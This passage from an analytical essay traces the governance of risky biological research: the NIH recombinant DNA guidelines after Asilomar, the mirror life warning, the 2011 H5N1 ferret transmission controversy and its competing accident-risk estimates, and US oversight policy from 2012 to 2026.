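In *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, Johnson (1982) traces how quickly NIH loosened these rules. By 1978 officials had concluded that the first version was stricter than necessary. They issued a new one with a procedure for making changes in public, and added 14 members to the advisory committee, six of them from outside biology. In January 1980 NIH lowered the requirements for many experiments with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80% of studies used, and in July 1981 it exempted research with that strain altogether. Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter,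 co-wrote a proposal to make all the rules voluntary. In February 1982 the committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

Members of Congress introduced several bills, including one for a total moratorium until someone had assessed the risks, but Congress passed none of them. The National Library of Medicine says that no state or local controls became law either, but Johnson, writing at the time, reports that several states and local governments had adopted ordinances. NIH could enforce its rules on most of the field without a new law, because it funded the vast majority of the research and could withdraw the funding.

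### Judgements of Asilomar

Berg and Singer consider the episode a success. By 1995, researchers had done millions of recombinant DNA experiments with no documented hazard to public health, and good high schools were teaching the method. Berg and Singer think scientists' early caution helped persuade officials to choose guidelines, which they could loosen as knowledge grew, instead of restrictive national laws.

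The good safety record is weaker evidence for Asilomar than it looks, because the organisms may never have been dangerous, even without rules. But the record doesn't show that the moratorium was a mistake either, because nobody in 1974 knew how the experiments would turn out. Finding out more was worth a seven-month delay to a small part of the field.

The historian Luis Campos, quoted in Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, finds three competing stories about the conference. Some people remember it as a model of self-government, some as a needless disruption of good science, and some as an elitist attempt to escape regulation.

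The charge of elitism dates from the conference itself. Science for the People sent an open letter, signed by working molecular biologists among others, arguing that the profession could not wisely regulate this research alone. The group wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a larger role in the decision. Attendees never formally discussed the letter. For the 50th anniversary, Shobita Parthasarathy argued that the meeting reinforced the idea that only scientific experts should guide such rules (Ford School of Public Policy, *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South*, 2025). In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) thinks that this kind of self-regulation protected scientists' autonomy for a while but eventually reduced public trust.

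Berg and Singer reply that the organisers deliberately left ethics and law off the agenda, partly because they had little time and partly because applications such as altering human genes were still remote. This is a fair defence of a meeting called to decide whether some experiments could restart, but it is much less convincing about biological weapons. Containment protects against accidents but does nothing to stop a government that wants to release the organism. According to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), the organisers knew that many participants were worried about weapons, but they excluded the subject because they feared an alarmist reaction, and pointed out that a 1972 treaty already covered it. Five Soviet scientists attended the conference, and the Soviet Union, which had signed the treaty, was secretly expanding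 its weapons programme at the time. In 1982 the NIH committee also said the treaty was enough when it declined to add a ban on weapons work to the guidelines.

The anniversary meeting in February 2025 was much broader, with 300 participants from 25 countries and many disciplines, according to Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026). Biological weapons were among its main themes. But the historian Matthew Cobb, in the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, found that the participants' interests were too varied for a single discussion like the one in 1975. The earlier meeting probably reached a decision in under four days partly because nearly everyone there did the same kind of work.

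### The mirror life warning

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same hand for each kind of molecule. Its DNA is "right-handed", and the building blocks of its proteins are "left-handed". A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Scientists might eventually build one, but evolution could not produce one from existing life because it works in small steps and can't flip all the molecules at once.

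In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues asked scientists not to create mirror bacteria. Some of them had long hoped to create such bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious. They write that early work in the field was motivated by curiosity as well as by its possible uses.

Their main concern is that a mirror bacterium might go largely unnoticed by the immune systems of people, animals and plants, which recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules. It might then multiply until it killed its host. Many of the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. The scientists could not rule out that its spread through the environment would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.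 Drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy them across every ecosystem.

Scientists at Asilomar responded to an uncertain danger with containment. Adamala and colleagues reject containment for mirror bacteria, even those designed to survive only in the laboratory, because accidents happen in the most secure facilities, organisms evolve, and other people could copy the work without the safeguards. They recommend that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that the danger is not extraordinary, that funders refuse to support attempts, and that governments consider controls on a few of the technologies that would make such organisms possible. They do not want new restrictions on most research with mirror molecules, which may lead to longer-lasting medicines.

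### Doubts about the warning

The case against mirror life is a chain of inferences about organisms that don't exist, and Adamala and colleagues call their analysis "necessarily uncertain". One doubt is whether a mirror bacterium could compete, since many natural nutrients would be the wrong shape for it to use. They consider this a real handicap but think the bacterium could still grow in many places. A great deal depends on whether they are right. James Smith, a coauthor, told 80,000 Hours that a mirror bacterium could cause harm just by growing.

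A sceptic could also point to recombinant DNA, where eminent scientists raised a similar alarm and the danger proved minimal. The scientists who warned against mirror bacteria argue that making them would bring few benefits that other methods could not. But according to Berg and Singer, hardly anyone at Asilomar foresaw how much recombinant DNA would do for biology, and experts may be no better at predicting the benefits of mirror life.

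This is a good reason to be modest about the forecast, but it does little to justify building the organism. Biologists could learn about recombinant DNA through many small experiments with weakened bacteria, relaxing the rules as the experiments went well, but a single escape of a mirror bacterium might be irreversible. Researchers can test the argument more safely by studying how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. The authors recommend such work as long as it creates neither the bacteria nor their key precursors.

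The limits of permitted research are harder to define. Chemists have good reasons to make larger and more complex mirror molecules, but some of that progress could also bring a mirror organism closer. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that prevention is proving more difficult than one might expect, even though John Glass, a synthetic biologist who signed the warning, said in 2025 that "pretty much everyone" agreed with it. The warning may also have created what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, since many more people now know about mirror bacteria. But if the scientists had kept quiet, laboratories might have continued working towards mirror bacteria without knowing the risk.

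The discussion has moved from scientists towards governments. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with "Mirror Life"* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) commented on a workshop about the biosafety and biosecurity of mirror life. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) described scientists campaigning for a ban or at least heavy restrictions. The United States listed mirror organisms in its 2026 policy on dangerous biological research. In November 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) explained the science for officials who might be new to the subject and put the technology 10 to 30 years away. The same month, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported that it may now be possible to detect mirror life, which would help if prevention failed.

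### Conditions for stopping

Both calls came from people who could have done the work themselves. In 1974 only a few laboratories were using the new methods, and the leaders of several of them signed the letter. Mirror life could be easier to control in this respect because it is so expensive. Smith cites estimates that creating it would cost $500 million to $1 billion, given the current state of the science. Few organisations could spend that much without a funder noticing, although a government could.

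Shared norms helped, but they were not enough on their own. In 1971 Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at NIH, was reluctant to hand out samples of some hybrid viruses unless the recipients agreed to take precautions. Watson, who wanted the samples for Cold Spring Harbor, listed ways he could force Lewis to provide them. NIH later made outside researchers sign an agreement before they received such viruses, and a number of them broke it. The same community reportedly observed the moratorium without exception three years later. The moratorium was far more public, so anyone who broke it risked their reputation, and everyone knew it would be reviewed within months.

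The biologists also had selfish reasons for caution. Their own staff would have been the first to fall ill, and a serious accident could have brought lawsuits and legislation. Grace considers legal liability, the threat of legislation and the size of the field in a case study of Asilomar. These scientists cared about more than satisfying their curiosity, so a warning could appeal to their other concerns.

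Finally, none of them had to give up a finished result. The officials who ran the Tuskegee study had decades of data and would not abandon them, and the bird flu researchers of 2011 had already made their virus when the argument over their work began. In 1974 nobody had made the organisms that Berg's group feared most, and no industry sold products made with recombinant DNA. The commercial situation changed in 1980, when the US Supreme Court allowed patents on genetically engineered life and Congress passed the Bayh-Dole Act, which let universities own inventions made with federal money. According to South Seattle Emerald, researchers then stopped discussing their work openly for fear of competitors, and Asilomar probably could not be repeated now. Berg had similar doubts by 2008, as InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* notes. Calls to pace AI development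 face this difficulty too, since the companies involved already have products to protect. Mirror life has no products and no investors who depend on it, so scientists can still renounce it with little to lose.

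## The bird flu transmission experiments of 2011

In 2011 two teams of virologists reported that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to help prevent a natural pandemic. They had already made the viruses by the time biosecurity experts debated the risks. The debate was first about whether journals should publish the results, and only later about whether anyone should do such experiments.

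### What the two teams asked

H5N1 mostly infects birds. People seldom catch it, but about 60% of those with confirmed infections have died. It has not caused a human pandemic because it does not spread easily from person to person, and before 2011 nobody knew whether it could evolve to do so. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) recall in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* that expert opinion on the danger varied widely, and that some influenza specialists doubted H5N1 was a major threat. Despite this disagreement, some governments were stockpiling vaccine.

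Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the universities of Wisconsin–Madison and Tokyo tried to settle the question by experiment. They used ferrets because flu in ferrets resembles human flu in some ways. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, both groups were looking for genetic markers of spread between mammals, which health officials could watch for in wild viruses. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* explains that both worked under an NIH grant.

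Both groups found, using different methods, that H5N1 could become transmissible between ferrets. This made a natural pandemic look more plausible, although the experiments could not show how likely one was.

Scientists call this gain-of-function research, which gives a biological agent a new or stronger property. Most of it is harmless, and the dispute is about experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. The experiments were also dual-use research, which has a legitimate purpose but produces results that someone could use to cause harm.

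Fouchier presented the work at a conference in Malta in September 2011. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* reports that he called the experiment "stupid" and its success "very bad news", and described the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The press accepted his description of the danger.

### The request to withhold details

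Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee of experts, to review both. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The recommendation was not binding. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the board's explanation, in which the board called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences.

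The board's main fear was misuse. Its chair, Paul Keim, told Scientific American that "the worst-case scenarios here are just enormous" (*Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*). The members also worried about accidents. Butler and Ledford explain in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that the members thought the details would attract more laboratories to the work, each of which would be another place a virus could escape from.

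In Bostrom's terms, the board wanted to contain a data hazard but accept an idea hazard. It could hardly have contained the idea, because Fouchier had already announced that the experiment worked. The members also thought the world needed the warning.

The World Health Organization (WHO) raised a different concern, that withholding the results from countries where H5N1 was circulating could damage its network for sharing viruses, through which the researchers had obtained their samples. The network depends on countries sharing the viruses found on their territory. In 2011, after years of difficult negotiation, governments had agreed that countries supplying samples should also share in the benefits of the research.

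### The 2012 moratorium and the WHO meeting

On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day moratorium on work to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and on experiments with the viruses that already spread between ferrets. *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that Keim had promoted the idea with Fouchier and Kawaoka, modelled partly on the recombinant DNA moratorium. The NSABB also called this "another Asilomar-type moment".

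The resemblance was limited because the flu researchers already had their main result. They also did not accept that the work was unsafe. In their letter, quoted by The Independent, they attributed the pause to "a perceived fear" that the viruses might escape.

In February the WHO brought 22 people to Geneva, including the researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and censored papers under tight security and concluded that censorship would not work. No system existed for giving the details only to scientists who needed them, and creating one would take too long. The methods were also familiar enough that a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. The group preferred full publication after a review of laboratory safety and an effort to explain the research to the public, with the moratorium continuing in the meantime. According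 to CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication*, Keim and Anthony Fauci, whose institute at NIH funded the work, did not support publishing in full.

The meeting was a poor test of whether the experiments were wise. The WHO had asked participants to find practical answers about publication and storage and to leave the broader social questions for later, and several participants were judging their own work.

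### The board's reversal

The NSABB met again on March 29 and 30. Fouchier and Kawaoka had revised their papers, and the members also saw unpublished data on the virus in the wild and received a classified security briefing. This time they voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after some clarifications.

The majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to do harm in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also gave more weight to the benefits for surveillance and to the danger that secrecy would harm international cooperation. The six dissenters thought the virus in Fouchier's paper did spread through the air and seemed as dangerous as the original, so the paper could help someone misuse it almost immediately. They also doubted that the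 virus would evolve in nature as it had in the laboratory. If it did not, the findings might distract health officials from more important changes.

Part of the disagreement came from how Fouchier had first presented his results. He now emphasised that the virus spread less readily than seasonal flu and that no ferret had died after catching it through the air. Michael Imperiale, a board member, said the original paper had led members to believe that airborne infection was lethal.

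The board could also no longer choose the compromise it had unanimously supported in December. *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* reports that officials told the members that censoring the papers would trigger export controls and that sharing the details selectively was not feasible. The members therefore had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Their vote for publication is weaker evidence that the papers were safe than it would have been with the compromise available. Outsiders also could not check the secret part of the evidence.

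NIH's director and the US health secretary accepted the recommendations. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's that June. The moratorium was planned for 60 days but lasted about a year. In October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that experts had examined the safety questions carefully. But those experts disagreed about containment. Advisers to the Dutch government thought the existing precautions in Rotterdam were enough, while Canada's public health agency wanted the highest level of containment for any H5N1 virus that could spread efficiently between people.

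### The Dutch export licence

The US decision did not settle the matter for Fouchier, who worked in the Netherlands. On March 7, 2012, the Dutch health minister told parliament that Fouchier needed an export permit to send detailed information about the virus outside the European Union, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012). According to slides from UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office, the American debate had surprised the Dutch government, which saw an export licence as the only instrument available.

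Fouchier at first refused to apply. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) notes that publishing without a licence could have meant up to six years in prison. He applied under protest and received the licence in April. Erasmus Medical Center then went to court to challenge the principle that scientists need the state's permission to publish.

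A district court ruled for the government in September 2013. The decision meant that similar H5N1 studies in the Netherlands would also need a permit, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. The European Society for Virology complained to the European Commission. In mid-2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling without deciding the principle. It found only that the lower court should never have heard the case, because Fouchier had already applied for a licence and received one.

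### The case for the experiments

Supporters mainly argued that the experiments would help with surveillance and vaccines. If health officials know which genetic changes help the virus spread between mammals, they can look for those changes in samples from birds and people and respond early. Participants in the WHO meeting thought the findings might also help with developing vaccines and testing other countermeasures. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) report in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent teams to Cambodia partly because viruses there carried changes that the ferret experiments had identified.

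A second argument is that the experiments proved H5N1 could spread between mammals, which sceptics had doubted and less direct research could only suggest. The blog virology.ws, which defended such experiments, even called it wrong to justify them on the grounds of better vaccines and surveillance, and accused critics of misunderstanding their purpose. Scientists for Science, a group that included Fouchier and Kawaoka, argued in 2014 that the results of such research are often unexpected, which makes it hard to weigh benefits against risks in advance. This part of the defence appeals more to curiosity than to public health. It is also hard to use it to justify one experiment over another, since safer research can produce surprises too.

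### The case against them

The critics worried most that someone would use the published details to make a weapon or that a virus would escape by accident. *A Plea for Caution* weighed a limited benefit, which would matter only if an unlikely event occurred, against enormous harm if the virus escaped. The essay conceded that nobody knew whether the altered viruses could cause a human pandemic, but noted that the purpose of the experiment was to mimic adaptation to humans.

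Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, based their objection on the Nuremberg Code, the rules drawn up after the Second World War for experiments on people. Under the code, a dangerous experiment must promise benefits that no other method can provide. Lipsitch and Galvani thought researchers could learn as much, and probably more, from computer models, parts of the virus that cannot cause an infection, and comparisons of existing viruses. They also recommended work on a universal flu vaccine, which would be useful whichever strain caused the next pandemic.

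Critics doubted that the promised surveillance would work. A genetic change that helps one strain to spread may do nothing in another, so a list of warning signs can mislead. Most H5N1 sequences were more than eight months old when they reached the main public database. When another bird flu, H7N9, began infecting people in China, most live bird markets stayed open despite much stronger evidence of danger than a genetic marker could give.

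Fouchier and Kawaoka said in CIDRAP's *Experts call for alternatives to 'gain-of-function' flu studies* that the alternatives were useful but could not give solid conclusions. Kawaoka added, in an article reposted by TRANSCEND as *Virus Experiments Risk Unleashing Global Pandemic, Study Warns*, that his group was already doing many of them. The reply is strongest on the narrow question of whether H5N1 can spread between mammals, because only experiments with an intact virus can answer that conclusively. But Lipsitch and Galvani were asking how best to protect people from flu, and a conclusive answer about spread between mammals may not help much with that. Lipsitch and Inglesby saw no sign that the experiments had changed preparations for an H5N1 pandemic.

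### Two estimates of the accident risk

In 2014 accidents at US government laboratories turned attention from misuse to safety, and that October the government paused funding for some gain-of-function research. Lipsitch and Inglesby supported the pause and offered a rough calculation. American laboratories working with dangerous pathogens had reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, in 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Models of influenza put the chance that one infected worker would start a widespread outbreak at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the two gives

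0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001

0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012

or roughly a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does this work. They then assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's seven billion people and kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. They give the death toll as 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the lower figure looks like a slip, because their own assumptions give about 17 million. The expected toll came to between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

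In January 2015, Fouchier used the same infection reports in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* and concluded that his laboratory would cause an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years.

The two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million. Fouchier noted that none of the reported infections involved a virus, and he calculated the rate per worker, which came to less than one in 70,000 per year. He then lowered his estimate of the risk for each precaution in Rotterdam and for the properties of the virus. Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed each of these steps.

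| Fouchier's assumption | Risk divided by | Lipsitch and Inglesby's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed cabinets, trained staff, work in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | About 3 | The original infection rate already reflects vaccination for many pathogens |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Someone has to notice the exposure |
| Vaccinated and treated staff shed less virus | 100 | Probably 5 to 8, if treatment is prompt and works |
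| Quarantine | 100 | No data support the number, and it again requires someone to notice |
| The virus suits ferrets better than people | 2 | The experiments were meant to predict spread in people |

They also argued that a record of no viral infections proved little. With none in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 2,044, or about 0.15%, close to the figure they had used.

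Changing individual numbers in the table does not close the gap. If we divide by 8 instead of 100 for reduced shedding and ignore quarantine, Fouchier's estimate becomes about one outbreak in 26 million years, which is still very reassuring. The more serious problem is that he multiplies the precautions as if they fail independently, when a single mistake can defeat most of them. In three incidents at the CDC in 2014, staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they thought it was harmless or did not know it was contaminated. Sealed cabinets do not protect people in another building, and nobody quarantines a worker who is not known to have been exposed.

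Ord and colleagues' formula for risk accounts for the chance that a safety argument is flawed. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that Fouchier's safeguards would not work as he assumed, and that in that case the risk would be one in 10,000 per year, Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure. The total risk would be about one in 10 million per year, more than 3,000 times Fouchier's estimate.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure has weaknesses too. It might be too high, as they acknowledged, because it applies an average from many laboratories and pathogens to a facility with much stricter precautions. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* notes that none of the infections reported in those years spread to anyone else, although many dangerous pathogens are much less contagious than flu.

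A later study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the chance of an accidental pandemic from all US research of this kind at 0.002% to 0.1% per year, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. Gryphon was less pessimistic than Lipsitch and Inglesby, because its highest estimate for all US research matches their upper figure for a single laboratory. But even its lowest estimate is hundreds of thousands of times higher than Fouchier's for Rotterdam, and the number of laboratories cannot explain that difference.

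If a virus that spreads between ferrets is unlikely to spread between people, the experiment is safer, but its results are a less reliable warning. Lipsitch and Inglesby suppose that one in four such viruses would be dangerous to people. The accident risk would then be a quarter as large, but officials who relied on the results would focus on the wrong virus three times out of four. Lipsitch and Inglesby think this could make the research worse than useless for surveillance. That seems too strong, since being right one time in four might be better than officials could do without the research. But Fouchier cannot use the difference between ferrets and people to lower his estimate of the risk and still claim the full public health benefit.

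### Review after the result

The experiments had some oversight. The NSABB found that both groups had worked under rigorous safety conditions, and US officials inspected the laboratories, but these checks mainly concerned whether the researchers could handle the virus safely. Epstein (2025) writes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the United States had no general policy for research that could create a pandemic pathogen. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* adds that there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results once scientists had submitted them to a journal.

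By the time the board met, it was too late to make most of the important choices. Two laboratories already had the viruses. The WHO group saw no purpose in destroying them, because they might be useful for research. Destroying them would also not have erased the knowledge of how to make them. The researchers had their careers and a finished paper at stake, and public health officials had a warning they wanted to use. The board voted unanimously to withhold the details, but that vote stood for only three months.

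The dangerous result was one possible answer to the question in the research plan, so a reviewer could have asked beforehand what would happen if the answer was yes. A surprising discovery would have been harder to review in time. The NSABB said that scientists and officials should identify such problems early in the research, not when a paper is ready for publication.

Anyone reviewing the experiments beforehand would have had less information. The majority on the board changed its mind partly because of what the researchers had learned about how their viruses behaved, and Lipsitch and Inglesby point out that nobody could be sure before the experiment that vaccines and drugs would work against whatever it produced. Such a reviewer might well have rejected research that later looked acceptable, but approving it would have meant relying on protections that nobody had tested against the new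 virus.

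## United States rules on dangerous biological research, 2012 to 2026

Since the bird flu dispute began, the US government has tried several times to have dangerous experiments reviewed before they start, and in 2026 it stopped funding some kinds of research. Nearly all of its rules are conditions of federal funding, so a laboratory that takes no federal money can avoid most of them.

### Lists, a pause and a review panel

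In March 2012, while the bird flu papers were still unpublished, the government issued its first policy on dual-use research. Federal agencies had to search the projects they funded for work with 15 listed pathogens and toxins, including H5N1, that might lead to any of seven kinds of dangerous result. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* describes two more documents that officials released in February 2013, a month after the flu researchers ended their moratorium. In September 2014, a second dual-use policy made universities and other institutions responsible for identifying such work themselves.

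The list of 15 was easy to apply, but it left out the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. In October 2014, after the accidents at federal laboratories, the government paused funding for gain-of-function research on both viruses and on influenza (Reason, 2025). Officials asked privately funded scientists to join the pause but could not require them to.

The pause ended in December 2017, when the US health department adopted a framework for reviewing research that might create an enhanced pandemic pathogen. Reviewers had to consider, among other things, whether a safer method could answer the same question. Lipsitch and Galvani had asked for much the same test. But a project that passed review could go ahead no matter how dangerous the pathogen was.

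### The policy that never took effect

In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued a policy that, according to NIH, merged and replaced those of 2012, 2014 and 2017. It required special review for more experiments than before, although Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) notes that it was narrower than a proposal from the previous year. Lipsitch gave it an A minus in an article by Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He thought it much clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed by how little the public would learn about the risky projects.

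*Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers who would have to apply the policy. Participants supported its goals but complained of undefined terms and missing guidance. One said that people "literally don't know how to apply this". Participants also expected institutions to interpret the same rule differently.

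The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but on May 5 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told OSTP to revise or replace it within 120 days. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the order also called for ending federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern or those with inadequate oversight, and for suspending such research in the United States until the new policy was ready. On May 7, NIH stopped accepting new applications for this research. In June it issued *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* (2025), a notice about projects already under way.

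For more than a year, researchers faced a ban whose scope was unsettled. In July 2025 the Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older policies still governed research that the 2024 policy would have covered. That month the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations to protest against the suspension of dozens of grants. OSTP missed its September deadline by almost 11 months.

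Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports 40 suspended projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Scientists objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the suspended work was on antibodies and had no direct connection to a pathogen. The suspensions are evidence of how officials applied the 2025 order, but not of how reviewers will apply the policy that followed, which has a longer definition and a separate procedure for uncertain cases.

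### A judgement of risk

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated July 20, but officials released it on July 28. It replaces every policy described above. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya announced it in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

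The main change is that there is no longer a list of pathogens. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the new approach as centred on what the research might lead to. A "biological agent" is now almost any microorganism, infectious material or toxin that can harm a living thing, or even spoil food or damage equipment. Federal agencies may not fund research with such an agent if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

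1. making the agent's harmful consequences worse, which includes creating mirror organisms
2. disrupting a beneficial immune response to the agent, or the effect of a vaccine
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or preventive treatments, or harder to detect
4. making the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate
5. changing which hosts or tissues the agent can infect
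6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to the agent
7. creating or reconstituting an agent that is eradicated or extinct

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". These are substantial harms to areas such as public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment, and they may include an information hazard. The ban would therefore not affect a student who breeds a slightly hardier strain of a harmless soil bacterium. The bird flu experiments would almost certainly fall under it, because their purpose was to make H5N1 more transmissible.

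The ban also covers researchers who have no wish to make a pathogen more dangerous, if their experiment has a substantial risk of doing so. This suits cases where someone seeking an answer causes harm without wanting to.

The policy uses the term "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research for work whose danger is less certain but which could lead to one of the seven outcomes and to the same serious consequences. Scientists with relevant expertise would have to expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", so an outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. Agencies may fund this work after an independent review.

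The policy gives no number for either a substantial risk or a non-trivial likelihood, although one means a ban and the other a review. ASM called the distinction ambiguous. According to a footnote, some research will help to develop vaccines and treatments, and that benefit should be weighed against the possible harm. The apparently absolute ban therefore includes a judgment on which two honest reviewers could differ.

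### From the researcher's attestation to the review body

Before applying for federal money, the principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project, must make the first decision about whether the research meets either definition and attest to the answer in writing. An official at the institution certifies that the application is accurate.

If the answer may be yes, the investigator takes the project to an institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people who know enough biology to judge the work and have no conflict of interest. The policy encourages institutions to include members of the local community. The committee and the investigator write an initial analysis of the risks and benefits and then, if an agency is interested in funding the project, a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks.

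Under the 2026 policy, that plan must change the experiment itself so that it does not become dangerous gain-of-function research. A more secure laboratory does not make a prohibited experiment eligible for funding, whereas the Asilomar recommendations usually allowed a more dangerous experiment to go ahead under stricter containment. In this respect the policy is closer to the warning against mirror life than to Asilomar.

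The agency sends the assessment and plan to a single government-wide review body, with experts in fields from microbiology and clinical medicine to cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement. According to Huxiu, this body replaces review by the funding agencies. It should make a recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable", or within 30 days if a declared emergency or national security makes the research urgent. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, and it must report publicly on its recommendations every year.

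The body's independence is harder to judge. The funding agencies set it up, some of its members will be government officials, and it makes a recommendation to an agency that already wants to fund the project. It is still a clear improvement on 2011, when outside experts saw the bird flu research only after it was finished.

A larger weakness is that the body normally sees only what someone has sent it. If the investigator wrongly attests that a project is harmless, the error has to be caught by the institution, by the funding agency or in an audit. The review body may check up to 25% of these negative attestations each year, chosen at random. Suppose it checks the full 25%, and an investigator submits one mistaken attestation a year. The chance that all three of the first three escape an audit is

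0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.42

Since 25% is a maximum, the real chance of escaping an audit could be much higher. Random audits may deter a researcher who is thinking of lying, but they are a poor way to find one who has honestly misjudged the danger. Gillum and colleagues also cite research showing that high-status investigators often resist safety requirements. An institution that depends on their grants may be reluctant to enforce those requirements.

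### Unexpected results

Because reviewers can't anticipate every result, the policy also covers unexpected ones. If a project may meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, the investigator must halt it immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours, whether or not the review body approved the project. Research that becomes only potentially dangerous must also stop while the investigator and the institution reassess it.

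The rule would have brought the bird flu results to officials' attention months earlier than a journal submission did, but only after the experiments had produced them. When an investigator reports a result, the organism may already be in the freezer, and the policy doesn't specify what should happen to it. The policy does ask researchers to plan how to control sensitive information, which may include warning a journal before they submit a paper.

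An investigator who fails to recognise and report such a result may lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation may also count against the institution. Compliance is also a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money.

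These are heavy penalties for failing to notice something, especially under a definition that specialists find ambiguous. They give researchers a good reason to report early, but a stronger one to avoid any subject that might fall under the definition. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, as saying that the policy was meant "to put a chill" on all kinds of infectious disease research.

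### Horsepox and private money

In January 2018 the virologist David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta reported that they had synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox that no longer seemed to exist in nature. Tonix, an American drug company, had paid for the work and hoped to use the virus as a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox is not known to be a danger to people. The result alarmed critics and was, in Bostrom's terms, an idea hazard, because it suggested that someone could also recreate smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people before its eradication.

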